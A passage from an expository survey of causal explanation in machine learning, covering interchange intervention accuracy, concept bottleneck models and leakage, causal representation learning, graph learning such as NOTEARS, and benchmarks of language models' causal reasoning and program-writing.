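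Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the causal model as a variable and repeated the process, which led them to add A as another variable. They thus recovered the structure of the whole formula, starting from only the final answer. The task was favourable because they knew the formula and could recognize the missing pieces. They also applied the method to factual recall and to tracking which things belong together in a text, where the missing variables are less obvious.

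Sorting inputs by whether the causal model explains them is more useful than the average to someone who wants a reason for one particular decision. A bank whose causal model of its network held for 95% of swaps could check whether a given applicant belonged to the group that the model explains.

### How many swaps are enough

Researchers usually estimate interchange intervention accuracy from a sample, because trying every pair of inputs would take too long. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical guarantees to such estimates. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance and chooses them at random, then with 95% confidence the true score lies within

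√( ln(40) / (2n) )

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps, the number that Sasaki and colleagues used in their main tests, this is about 4 percentage points. Getting within 1 point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This formula no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore gives wider margins that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version gives a margin of about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A refined version, which takes advantage of results that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in Asiaee's experiments.

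Researchers may also want to test more of the kinds of swap that have already failed, which would make the average look worse than it is. Asiaee's method corrects for this by giving less weight to swaps that the researcher chose more often than the original plan required. It also requires the researcher to state at the outset which inputs and swaps the score is meant to cover. Replacing a tenth of a causal model's variables at a time is a much milder test than replacing half, and can give the same explanation a different score. When Asiaee applied the method to published kinds of explanation for small networks, some explanations held up with high accuracy, but some apparent differences between competing methods were too small for the data to support.

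The guarantee accounts only for sampling error. Sutter and colleagues' untrained models passed every swap with a complicated map, so with enough swaps they would be certified too, unless the researcher had specified that the score must also cover names that weren't used to fit the map.

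## Building causal variables and arrows into neural networks

A causal model is hard to find inside a trained network, partly because nobody designed the network to contain one. Some researchers therefore build the parts of a causal model into the network from the start: named variables, arrows between them and equations.

### Variables that people name

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of named variables, then uses them to predict its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one for knee X-rays, built from two networks. The first scores ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. The second predicts how severe the arthritis is from those ten scores alone. As with interchange intervention training, someone has to choose the variables and supply their values for the training data.

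The answer depends only on the scores, so a user can correct a wrong score and get a new answer. If a radiologist notices that a high bone spur score came from a flaw in the image, they can set the score to zero, and the second network recomputes the grade. Changing a score also gives counterfactuals about the output, such as "if the model had not scored the gap as narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis".

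A network that predicts the grade directly from the picture and lists the features as a second output can't do this. Changing a listed feature wouldn't change the grade, so the list could describe the knee correctly without being the reason for the grade.

On knees, the bottleneck model was at least as accurate as a standard network, with a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44. Replacing two of its ten scores with radiologists' labels reduced the error to about 0.3. With photographs of 200 bird species and 112 features such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. The bottleneck models did better when the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training and then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. They were wrong 48% to 50% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the standard network.

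Koh and colleagues stress that a correction changes a value in the model, not in the patient. In their hypothetical example, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, but the second network could still use swelling to predict the grade. "The grade is high because of the swelling" would then correctly explain the network's output but be false as an explanation of the patient's arthritis.

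### What else a concept score contains

Even as a reason for the output, this explanation is faithful only if the score for swelling contains only information about swelling. The score is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry other information to the second network, which researchers call leakage.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates leakage with handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones, but the only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the pictures contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every picture, so the second network should do no better than guessing. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports the test with 3 and 4 as the concepts, and the model was right 67.3% of the time. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0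 does, so it might score 0.03 on "this is a 4" where a 0 scores 0.001, and the second network can learn from such differences.

In the simplest example, points fall into four clusters, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The correct outputs for these clusters are no, yes, no and yes, and the concept is whether a point is in the upper half. Knowing only the concept doesn't help predict the output, since each half contains one "yes" cluster and one "no" cluster. But the predicted probability that a point is in the upper half rises with height, so its exact value identifies the cluster. A model that used these probabilities was right 85.6% of the time.

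Rounding every score to yes or no brought both results down to about 50%, but it also discards genuine uncertainty, which is sometimes informative. Lockhart and colleagues therefore run the first network many times with random units switched off, round each result, and use the share of runs that gave "yes". This closed the leak on the digits, where the result was 50.2%. On a task where only uncertainty about the concept helped predict the answer, the method gave 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for plain rounding.

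Rounding may not fully solve the problem. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about digit pictures.

Leakage is also easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It may show up only when someone tries to correct a concept. Koh and colleagues trained a control model that put far more weight on the grade than on the concepts. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its errors.

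Some newer models avoid hand labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and an image-and-text model score them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that the concepts in one such design are never yes-or-no labels. To correct one, a user has to replace its raw activation with another number, which is less natural than ticking "no bone spur".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if nobody listed scales, but leakage lets the missing information through. The paper proposes training the model to answer well when every concept is set to its true value, so that correcting concepts still works even though their scores carry extra information.

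This trade seems sensible for prediction but less so for explanation. A bank's "income" score could also encode the applicant's postcode, and an applicant told that income decided the case would then be misinformed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. That is right about the world, where unlisted causes also affect outcomes. But if the second network receives only rounded concepts, they are its only input, and they do explain how it got from them to its answer.

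Concept bottleneck models still don't explain where their concepts came from. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A model could score "bone spur" correctly on most knees by using some other part of the picture.

### Arrows between the concepts

In a standard concept bottleneck model, arrows run from each concept to the answer but not between concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to smoking and a cough. A patient might wrongly conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer.

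In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let the network learn the arrows among the concepts. During training, it predicts each variable from the true values of the others, and a table of adjustable weights determines how much each prediction relies on each variable. The program drops weak connections and penalizes loops. A user can follow the resulting graph backwards from the answer.

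On photographs of faces, this model got 78.2% of labels right, compared with 79.6% for an ordinary network. But a correction to this model spreads along the arrows. After seven corrections, accuracy on the uncorrected labels rose by about 15 points. The standard models needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

In one test, Dominici and colleagues asked what would change if a particular person wore lipstick. The model also switched "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to yes. Lipstick doesn't put makeup on the rest of a face, so this is a poor account of the world, but it may accurately describe how the model infers one label from another, which is all they intend. They note that a model might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, although smoking causes the cancer.

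De Felice and colleagues want the graph to match the world as well. Their program first uses a standard search on the data, which leaves an arrow without a direction where the data don't settle it. A language model with access to relevant documents then judges each undecided arrow ten times, and the most frequent verdict wins. They tested this on five published systems whose true arrows are known:

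| System | True arrows | Errors from data alone | Errors after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped a lot with cell signalling but not with weather. These are well-known benchmarks, so its training text may have included some of the graphs. A bank's own data might be harder. Accuracy was close to an ordinary network's on most tasks, for example 80.5% against 80.0% on chest X-rays.

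Each variable in this model is a weighted sum of its direct causes, and another network sets the weights separately for each input. One loan applicant's decision might be 0.7 × income + 0.2 × savings, and the next applicant's 0.1 × income + 0.9 × savings. Each equation is a readable rule for one input, but it doesn't cover new cases. De Felice and colleagues do not claim to have found the true equations.

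They also set up an unfair hiring system, in which attractive applicants count as qualified and being qualified helps them get the job. Attractiveness affects hiring only through "qualified", so fixing "qualified" by hand should remove the influence of attractiveness. When they did this, the effect of "attractive" fell to exactly zero in their model. In a simple bottleneck model it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept there connects directly to the answer.

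The zero follows from the graph, which has no other path. However, in this design and in that of Dominici and colleagues, each variable also receives unnamed information directly from the photograph. Changing the "attractive" variable doesn't alter that information, so the test can't rule out that the network detects attractiveness in the photograph and uses it anyway.

A model with arrows among its concepts can give a chain of reasons for an output, such as "hired because qualified, and qualified because attractive". The chain may be incomplete, and it describes causes in the world only if the arrows are correct.

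### Variables recovered from raw data

All these models need a list of concepts. In an example from Kori and Russo, a robot looking at a table with a red block and a blue block receives only pixels. No single pixel is a useful variable for a causal model, since a nudge to the table changes thousands of them. Causal representation learning tries to recover latent variables, such as the blocks' positions, and the arrows between them. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out this programme in their 2021 paper *Toward Causal Representation Learning*.

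The main obstacle is that different variables can explain the same pictures. Suppose each picture of a block depends on two things, the block's position p and the brightness b of a lamp. They vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A network could store two other numbers instead:

- s = (p + b) / √2
- d = (p − b) / √2

The pair s and d are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and contain everything needed to redraw the picture. No number of pictures is enough to tell whether the real variables are p and b or s and d. But a network that stores p and b separately can carry out do(position = 2) by changing one number, while a network that stores s and d would have to change both.

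Statisticians say that p and b are not identifiable here, meaning that the data and the assumptions don't determine them uniquely. Some ambiguity is harmless, since two networks that store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots can make the same predictions, but mixing position with brightness is a problem. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, point out that this problem arises even when the variables are independent, and that arrows between them make it harder to solve.

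Data from a second environment can distinguish the true variables, p and b, from s and d. Suppose the lamp flickers more on another day, so the variance of b rises to 4 while p varies as before. The true variables are still independent, but s and d now have a correlation of −0.6. A learner that assumes the true variables stay independent in both environments can reject s and d. As with the causal hierarchy theorem, the extra information comes from a different kind of data rather than more of the same kind.

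Many proofs in this field rely on convenient changes, such as interventions that affect one variable at a time or completely cut a variable off from its causes. Ng and colleagues object that real changes are often messier. In biology, for example, RNA interference alters how a gene behaves without removing every other influence on it. Researchers also usually don't know which hidden variable has changed.

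Their theorem allows partial changes to several unknown variables at once, but the equations must have a particular form, such as a smooth function of the causes plus normally distributed noise, and the environments must differ in enough ways. For three variables in a chain, one of their conditions requires at least nine environments, and another requires more.

Even then, the method recovers all the arrows but may mix a variable with any of its causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. In the loan example, income is such a cause of savings, so the method might return savings − 0.3 × income instead of savings. This quantity is the applicant's personal term, and a bank officer who labelled it "savings" would give applicants wrong advice.

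### Tests in simulated and real scenes

These methods are difficult to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows the true latent variables. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, including falling balls, robots and traffic, with every variable recorded.

They used two main scores, R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). R² measures how well all the learned numbers together predict the true variables. MCC pairs each true variable with a single learned number and averages the strength of the correlations. If a network stores s and d instead of position and brightness, R² is a perfect 1, because s and d together determine both variables, but MCC is only 0.71. The table shows averages over three scenes, including a ball on a slope.

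| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that a network can extract these variables when it has the right answers to learn from. Three of the methods without the answers recovered most of the information as a block but did not separate the variables within it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call block recovery weaker but often more realistic in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, and two of the three methods aim only for block recovery.

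The scenes also broke some of the methods' assumptions, which made the comparison harder for them. "Sufficient change" needs more than twice as many environments as there are changing variables, but it had only four camera views. Its MCC clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a new scene with enough views. Wrong information about the environments was far more harmful than missing information. In another test, incorrect scene labels lowered the method's R² to −6.8; always guessing the average would have scored 0. On videos, none of the five methods tested had an MCC above about 0.25.

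Li and colleagues kept the same scenes but varied the learning task, such as redrawing the whole picture or filling in a hidden part. They found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the task it was paired with.

The scores themselves are unreliable. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, constructed artificial codes whose quality they knew in advance, and found that every common score fails in at least one common setting:

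- MCC reached 0.97 for codes that mixed the variables together, because the true variables were highly correlated.
- DCI-D, a score for how cleanly a code separates the variables, was perfect for a code that had lost nine variables out of ten.
- Random numbers with no connection to the pictures can get a respectable MCC. By the paper's formula, √(2 ln m / n), a code with m = 1,000 numbers tested on n = 100 samples would score about 0.37.

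Another difficulty is deciding what should count as a variable. An electrical resistor has a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage, but two physical laws link them, so only two can vary freely. A network that stores only temperature and current has therefore lost no information. According to Joshi and colleagues, no existing score can distinguish this harmless omission from the loss of an independent variable.

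Correlated variables and random matches make MCC too high, so they can't explain the low figures in CausalVerse. But the usual form of MCC can be too low when a method recovers a variable on a nonlinear scale.

In 2025, Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge tested methods for recovering causal variables on a real physical system. They shone coloured light through two polarizing filters into a camera, and set the colour and the filter angles themselves, so they knew the true variables. Although the experiment was simple and met the core assumptions of the theory behind the methods, every method failed to recover the variables. Most also failed on an even simpler simulated version, which suggests that noise in the real equipment was not the main problem.

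If these methods worked, a machine could give reasons using variables that nobody had listed for it. At present they often recover only a group of variables that they can't separate, so a robot could say at most that something among position, speed and brightness made the tower fall. Even a perfectly recovered variable would have no name, so a person would have to work out that "variable 7" is the position of the red block.

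### Learning the arrows

For ten variables that are already known and measured, there are about 4 billion billion ways to draw arrows without making a loop, far too many to try one by one. In 2018, Xun Zheng and three colleagues published NOTEARS, which turns this search into a problem that a computer can solve by small adjustments, as in training a neural network.

NOTEARS keeps a table W with a number for the strength of every possible arrow. It adjusts these numbers so that each variable is predicted as well as possible from the others, with a small penalty for extra arrows. Without a further restriction, it would let income predict savings and savings predict income. The restriction is

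h(W) = tr( exp(W ∘ W) ) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables. W ∘ W is the table with every entry squared, which keeps positive and negative arrows from cancelling out. Call this table A. The exponential of a table is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and "tr" adds up the diagonal.

The diagonal of A² is positive only where arrows lead from a variable back to itself in two steps, the diagonal of A³ only where they do so in three, and so on. If the graph has no loops, all these diagonals are zero, the diagonal of I adds up to d, and h is 0. With an arrow of 0.3 from income to savings and one of 0.2 back again, h is about 0.0036. Removing either arrow makes h 0. Because h changes smoothly, the program can compute which small changes to the weights would reduce it. Dominici and colleagues' penalty on loops works the same way, with a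 finite power in place of the exponential.

NOTEARS did very well on simulated data. In 2021, Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald argued that this success came largely from differences in the variables' scale. In the usual simulations, each variable adds its own noise to what it inherits from its causes, so variables further down the arrows vary more. The researchers wrote a very simple program that sorts the variables by increasing variance and predicts each one from those before it, and it did about as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did much worse.

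The loan example shows why units matter. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and personal terms have a standard deviation of 5. For each direction of the arrow, the total squared error is the variance of the cause plus the variance of the effect that the cause can't predict. The method selects the direction with the smaller total.

| Unit for savings | Income → savings | Savings → income |
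|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 425 | 225 |
| Hundreds of dollars | 2,900 | 6,264 |
| Both variables rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With both amounts recorded in thousands of dollars, the method would conclude that people earn more because they have saved more. Recording savings in hundreds reverses the arrow, and rescaling both variables to the same variance produces a tie. This happens because squared error is a poor guide to direction; the formula for loops works in any unit. Scale does carry information about direction if every variable has equally large noise, but few people would assume that about incomes, savings and blood pressures.

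A machine that learned its arrows this way could explain any variable in its table with a reason about the world that was explicit and easy to dispute. But whether it used income to explain savings or savings to explain income might depend on how a clerk had recorded the data.

### Equations fitted to a given graph

The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues use a small network in place of each equation. Somebody supplies the causal graph, so training doesn't have to determine which way the arrows point. Each network takes its variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs, and training adjusts all the networks together until the model produces data like the real records. Where the graph allows for a hidden common cause, the networks for the affected variables share a noise input.

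Models with the same graph can fit the records equally well and still disagree about an intervention, and Xia and colleagues use this disagreement to find out whether a question has an answer:

1. Train one model to fit the records while making the answer as high as possible.
2. Train another to fit the same records while making the answer as low as possible.
3. Compare the two. If they agree, every model with this graph that fits the records gives that answer. If they don't, the graph and the records leave the question open.

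For the machine that displays two matching digits, we want to know how often Y would be 1 if someone set X to 1. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and also allows for a hidden common cause, one model can behave like the copying machine and give 100%, while the other behaves like the hidden coin and gives 50%. If we are sure there is no hidden cause and remove it from the graph, both models must give 100%. For the invented hospital, where doctors prescribe based on blood pressure alone, both models should give 25% survival if everyone took the drug.

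Xia, Pan and Bareinboim later extended the method to counterfactuals. A randomized trial can't distinguish a drug that does nothing from one that saves half the patients and kills the other half. So if we ask what share of those who took the drug and died would otherwise have lived, one model can give 0% and the other 100%. The program should then not give a figure. Training is never perfect, so somebody has to decide how small a gap between the two answers counts as agreement.

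De Felice and colleagues consider such methods impractical in many cases because they require the true graph or at least a coarse causal model. A wrong graph can also lead both models to the same wrong answer.

With a correct graph, such a machine can state what an intervention would do, or report that its data can't settle the question, which few of the other systems here can do. But it can't write down the rule, because each equation is still a neural network, even though the variables are named and the arrows are explicit. If asked why a salary of 85 would lead to savings of 28, it could name income as the cause and compute the figure, but it couldn't give the term "0.3 × income", which isn't written anywhere inside it.

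## Language models that write causal models as graphs and programs

The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues need somebody to supply the arrows, and they can't write out the rules they learn. A language model can produce both. Given a description of the bank's loans, it can name the variables, state that income affects savings, and write the equations as a few lines of code. How much to trust the resulting causal model depends partly on where the language model gets its causal knowledge.

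### Causal knowledge from text

In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, an interview with the researchers Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, one of them recalls expecting ChatGPT to fail at causal questions because it had learned only from observations. It correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and that lung cancer does not cause smoking.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that such answers don't make a language model causal. They describe a "meta structural causal model", whose variables encode facts about other causal models, such as "smoking causes cancer". People write this fact down, so those words often appear in that order in text. A language model can learn the pattern as a correlation between words that happens to state a causal fact. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models rely on such correlations whenever they succeed at causal inference.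 In their tests, the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

In 2023 Pearl conceded to Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions no longer hold for text, which fits this account fairly well. People still had to run the experiments and imagine the what-ifs that the text describes.

Reciting may be good enough for well-known causes, since most doctors also learned about smoking from books. The difference between reciting a cause and working it out matters when nobody has written about the case, and we can't tell from questions about smoking whether a model could handle such a case.

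Text can also mislead a model about how common causes are. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey, cites several studies in which GPT models identify causes where there are none, possibly because writers mark causes with phrases like "led to" but rarely mention that two events were unrelated. Qwen models sometimes make the opposite mistake and answer that there isn't enough information when the passage contains enough. The survey also warns against drawing strong conclusions from high scores on simple counterfactual tests, where each question typically changes a single fact in a short scenario.

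### Causal questions answered in words

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tried to find questions that a model can't answer from memory. They kept a pair of events only if three strong models agreed, without seeing the passage, that neither event would normally cause the other. Each of their 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions. In one passage, a blocked artery cuts off blood to a man's heart muscle, which dies gradually over four hours without treatment. The questions are what caused the lack of blood, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

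| | Cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with examples in the prompt | 93.3% | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The models nearly match people at finding causes but fall well behind on counterfactuals. Difficulty with causal reasoning may not fully explain the drop, because a passage often states the cause outright, while the other answers have to be inferred. In half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash picked an option with no basis in the passage. Only 7% of these errors came from confusing cause and effect.

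Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, dropped the multiple-choice format. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. A model answers in prose, and GPT-5.4 scores the answer in three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims and draw labelled arrows between them, for example from "women flew in combat" to "the army was less short of pilots".
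2. Check each causal arrow against the answer. The graph score is the share of arrows that the answer explicitly supports.
3. Mark the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as explaining how the air force would have trained and assigned the women.

The final score is the average of the graph score and the mark for the requirements. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%. The other four scored between 52% and 56%. About half of GPT-5.5's weaker answers had gaps in the causal chain, where a consequence appeared without the steps leading to it.

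The judge came from the same model family as the winner, which could bias the scores, so Wang and colleagues scored everything again with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and GPT-5.5 got 65.06%. A bigger limitation is that the graph score measures whether the answer's text supports each arrow, so a clearly stated causal link gets full credit even if it is false. The score can also be too low, because GPT-5.4 draws the arrows and may draw one that the answer never implied. Human checkers rejected 8% to 11% of the arrows they looked at. The main results include no answers written by people, so it is hard to tell how far 64.62% is from what a well-informed person would score.

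Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, found a way to test a model without knowing the right answer. They call it double counterfactual consistency. Take Janet, who has 16 eggs, uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each:

1. The model answers the original question. Janet earns $18.
2. It changes a fact and answers again. With 20 eggs, she would earn $26.
3. It undoes the change and answers once more. The answer should be $18 again.

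A model that gives $20 in the first and last steps is wrong but consistent. Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school maths, most were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorized answers. On questions about short Python programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were accurate.

However, consistency is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because the model writes all three answers in one text and can copy the $18 from the first step. Nobody checks the $26. Lin and colleagues point out the copying problem for models trained to be consistent, and suggest running the steps separately where it matters. Still, drawing new responses until the first and last answers agreed improved accuracy on questions with altered facts, and took about four attempts on average.

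### Rules about nonsense words

A cleaner test of the parrot argument uses causal models that no one has written about. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write small causal models as Python programs with meaningless four-letter variable names. One rule might set "blen" to 1 whenever "dorv" is at least 2. The tested model is given the whole program and some observed values, and must work out what every variable would be after an intervention, or would have been in a counterfactual. Running the program gives the correct answers.

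| | Nonsense words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training on nonsense programs | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The theory that language models only recite their training text can't explain GPT-5.5's correct answers about nonsense words. But GPT-5.5 scored 16 points higher with medical terms, even though the program states every rule in both cases. This suggests that familiar content helps, though the medical programs may also have been easier. These questions test only whether a language model can apply a causal model it is given, not whether it can find one. None of the tests in this section covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

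The researchers trained the model in the table on its own solutions to questions about programs with two variables, keeping only those that matched the programs' results. They then moved on to four, six and eight variables. The model also improved on medical programs and on causal models described in plain English. In another experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned roughly as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5.

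Training on generated causal models helps with the problem that nobody can observe the true answer to a counterfactual about a patient. But the trained model still got most of the questions wrong, while a computer gets them all right by running the program. As with long addition, it seems more sensible to have the language model write the program and the computer run it.

Writing a correct causal program is also hard, at least for small models. Astorga and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to turn the NIH Stroke Scale, a points system that doctors use to grade strokes, into a causal program. It succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 when it added one variable at a time. For a standard model of lung disease with eight variables, the figures were 69 and 84.

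### A coffee shop as a program

CASSANDRA is a system that uses a program of this kind to make decisions. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, tested it on a simulated coffee shop, where the player buys stock and sets prices for 50 days. The language model is GPT-4.1-mini, and it works from a written description of the shop and records of earlier games:

1. **Write the fixed rules.** The language model writes Python functions for everything that involves no chance, such as what an action costs, what changes every day, and whether an action is allowed.
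2. **Correct them.** The system runs the functions on the records and looks for wrong predictions. For each one, the language model proposes several repairs to a single function. The system keeps the best repair only if it also improves predictions for other recorded days.
3. **Draft the arrows.** For quantities that involve chance, such as the number of customers and their satisfaction, the language model lists them in causal order and says which affect which. It drafts several graphs.
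4. **Improve the graph.** A search program changes arrows at random, without ever making a loop, and looks for the graph with the highest score.
5. **Fit the equations.** For each of these quantities, a small neural network learns from the records how its likely values depend on its direct causes, the day before and the player's action.
6. **Predict.** The system applies the fixed rules, then draws a value for each uncertain quantity, causes before effects. Repeating this gives many possible futures.

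A planning algorithm simulates different actions in this way, picks the one that leads to the most money, and plans again after every move. Once the program is written, the language model plays no part in the predictions.

The score in step 4 is

fit to the records − λ₁ × (arrows / variables²) + λ₂ × log(probability of "yes")

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers choose. To get the last term, the system asks the language model whether the graph agrees with the description and reads off the probability it gives to "yes". A probability of 0.9 costs the graph almost nothing, since its logarithm is about −0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Good data can outweigh the language model's opinion, and the reverse.

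Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared this graph with three alternatives. In the coffee shop, every version used the simulator's true fixed rules, so the differences come from the arrows alone. They also tested most of the versions on a harder game about running a theme park, where players often go bankrupt.

| Arrows between the uncertain quantities | Typical error in predicted money | Coffee shop: final money | Theme park: still in business after 50 days |
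|---|---|---|---|
| From the language model and the data | 128.8 | 9,951 | 95% |
| None | 126.1 | 4,853 | 29% |
| A chain in random order | 133.2 | 988 | 47% |
| Search from a random start, without the language model | 127.3 | 1,670 | not tested |

The four versions predict about equally well, yet one earns ten times as much as another, a difference that prediction error alone would not reveal. A version without arrows can simulate a day on which the shop is filthy, the customers are unhappy and a record crowd turns up. Each of these values is reasonable by itself, so the average error stays low, but a planner that relies on such simulations has no reason to keep the shop clean.

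The theme park test also included WALL-E, a system in which the language model itself predicts each next state. With the same kind of planner, WALL-E stayed in business in 27% of runs. Its failures were partly due to slow predictions. Each took 222 seconds, compared with 11 for CASSANDRA, and both systems had about an hour per move.

The search improved on the language model's draft. It found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which is true in the simulator but wasn't in the description. It also added a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk. The final graph still fitted the data well and agreed with the description, so neither part of the score revealed the mistake.

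The fixed rules are only as good as the description and the language model's guesses. In the theme park, a second copy of a ride adds less excitement than the first, but the documentation leaves out the formula for this reduction. WorldCoder, another program-writing system tested with the same language model, never found the formula. CASSANDRA also needs to know in advance which quantities involve chance. Somebody can look that up in a simulator, but a real café owner might have to guess.

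### Programs learned without text

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer, a neural network whose only input is pairs of observations from before and after a change, with no written description. It has to explain each change as a sequence of simple operations, without being given the operations.

The network has a fixed set of symbols that start out meaningless. Given a pair, it picks a symbol, applies the operation currently associated with it, compares the result with the "after" observation, then repeats with another symbol. Training adjusts the choice of symbols and the operations together. Each symbol must do the same thing in every example, which pushes the network towards reusable operations.

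In one test, an object moves around a 10 × 10 grid in one to three steps. Some basic moves never occur alone in training, so the training data may include "left, then down" but not "left" by itself. To check an explanation, Baek and colleagues take the program the network inferred from one pair and run it from a different starting position. The table shows how often this gave the right result when training included a third of the possible combinations.

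| | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Longer programs, up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Theorizer | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |
| One symbol for the whole change | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One list of numbers for the whole change | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The network in the last row could reproduce the "after" observation of a familiar pair 97.5% of the time. Its list of numbers had apparently stored the answer rather than the change, so the "explanation" was useless from any other starting point. A similar check would show if a bank's explanation of a refusal fitted only one applicant.

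Longer programs were much harder in arithmetic, where the operations are multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7. To explain how 73 became 273,750, for example, the network has to find four 5s, a 3 and a 2. It got programs of four to six steps right only 2% to 4% of the time. Sampling 1,024 candidate programs and choosing the best-supported one raised this to 52% to 71%, so the network seems to have learned the operations but often failed to pick the right sequence.

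These programs are less explicit than CASSANDRA's because they consist of numbered symbols whose meanings are stored in a neural network. A person has to try out symbol 12, for example, to learn that it moves things left. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the operations need not match human concepts or real causes. On a grid, "left, then down" and "down, then left" end in the same square, so a before-and-after pair can't show which happened. The experiments also covered only simple artificial worlds without chance events.

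### What the program explains and what it leaves out

Suppose the theme park planner hires a cleaner and the owner asks why. An engineer can delete the arrow from cleanliness to satisfaction, refit the affected equation, and run the planner again to see whether it still hires one. If it doesn't, the arrow was part of the reason for the hire. The engineer doesn't need to search a language model's weights, because the planner predicts outcomes using only the program. Some detail is still missing from the explanation, since the equations for uncertain quantities are neural networks.

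The same explanation is correct about the world only if the arrow is correct. If the planner bought extra milk because of the false link with coffee, the program would accurately report the reason, even though the purchase was a mistake. A person who knows the business could spot the false arrow and remove it.

Experiments can also correct a causal model, and a language model can help choose them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trained a small language model to propose interventions on a simulated system, such as do(X2 = 1.3), and used the results to fit the causal model's equations. With five variables, ACE's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method given the same number of experiments. But ACE takes the graph's arrows as known, so it improves the equations without checking whether the arrows are right.

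The program doesn't show why the language model wrote it that way. For CASSANDRA's false arrow, the search score shows how much of the support came from the records and how much from the language model's "yes", but the cause of that "yes" is somewhere in the model's weights. The engineer can ask the language model why it answered "yes", but its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

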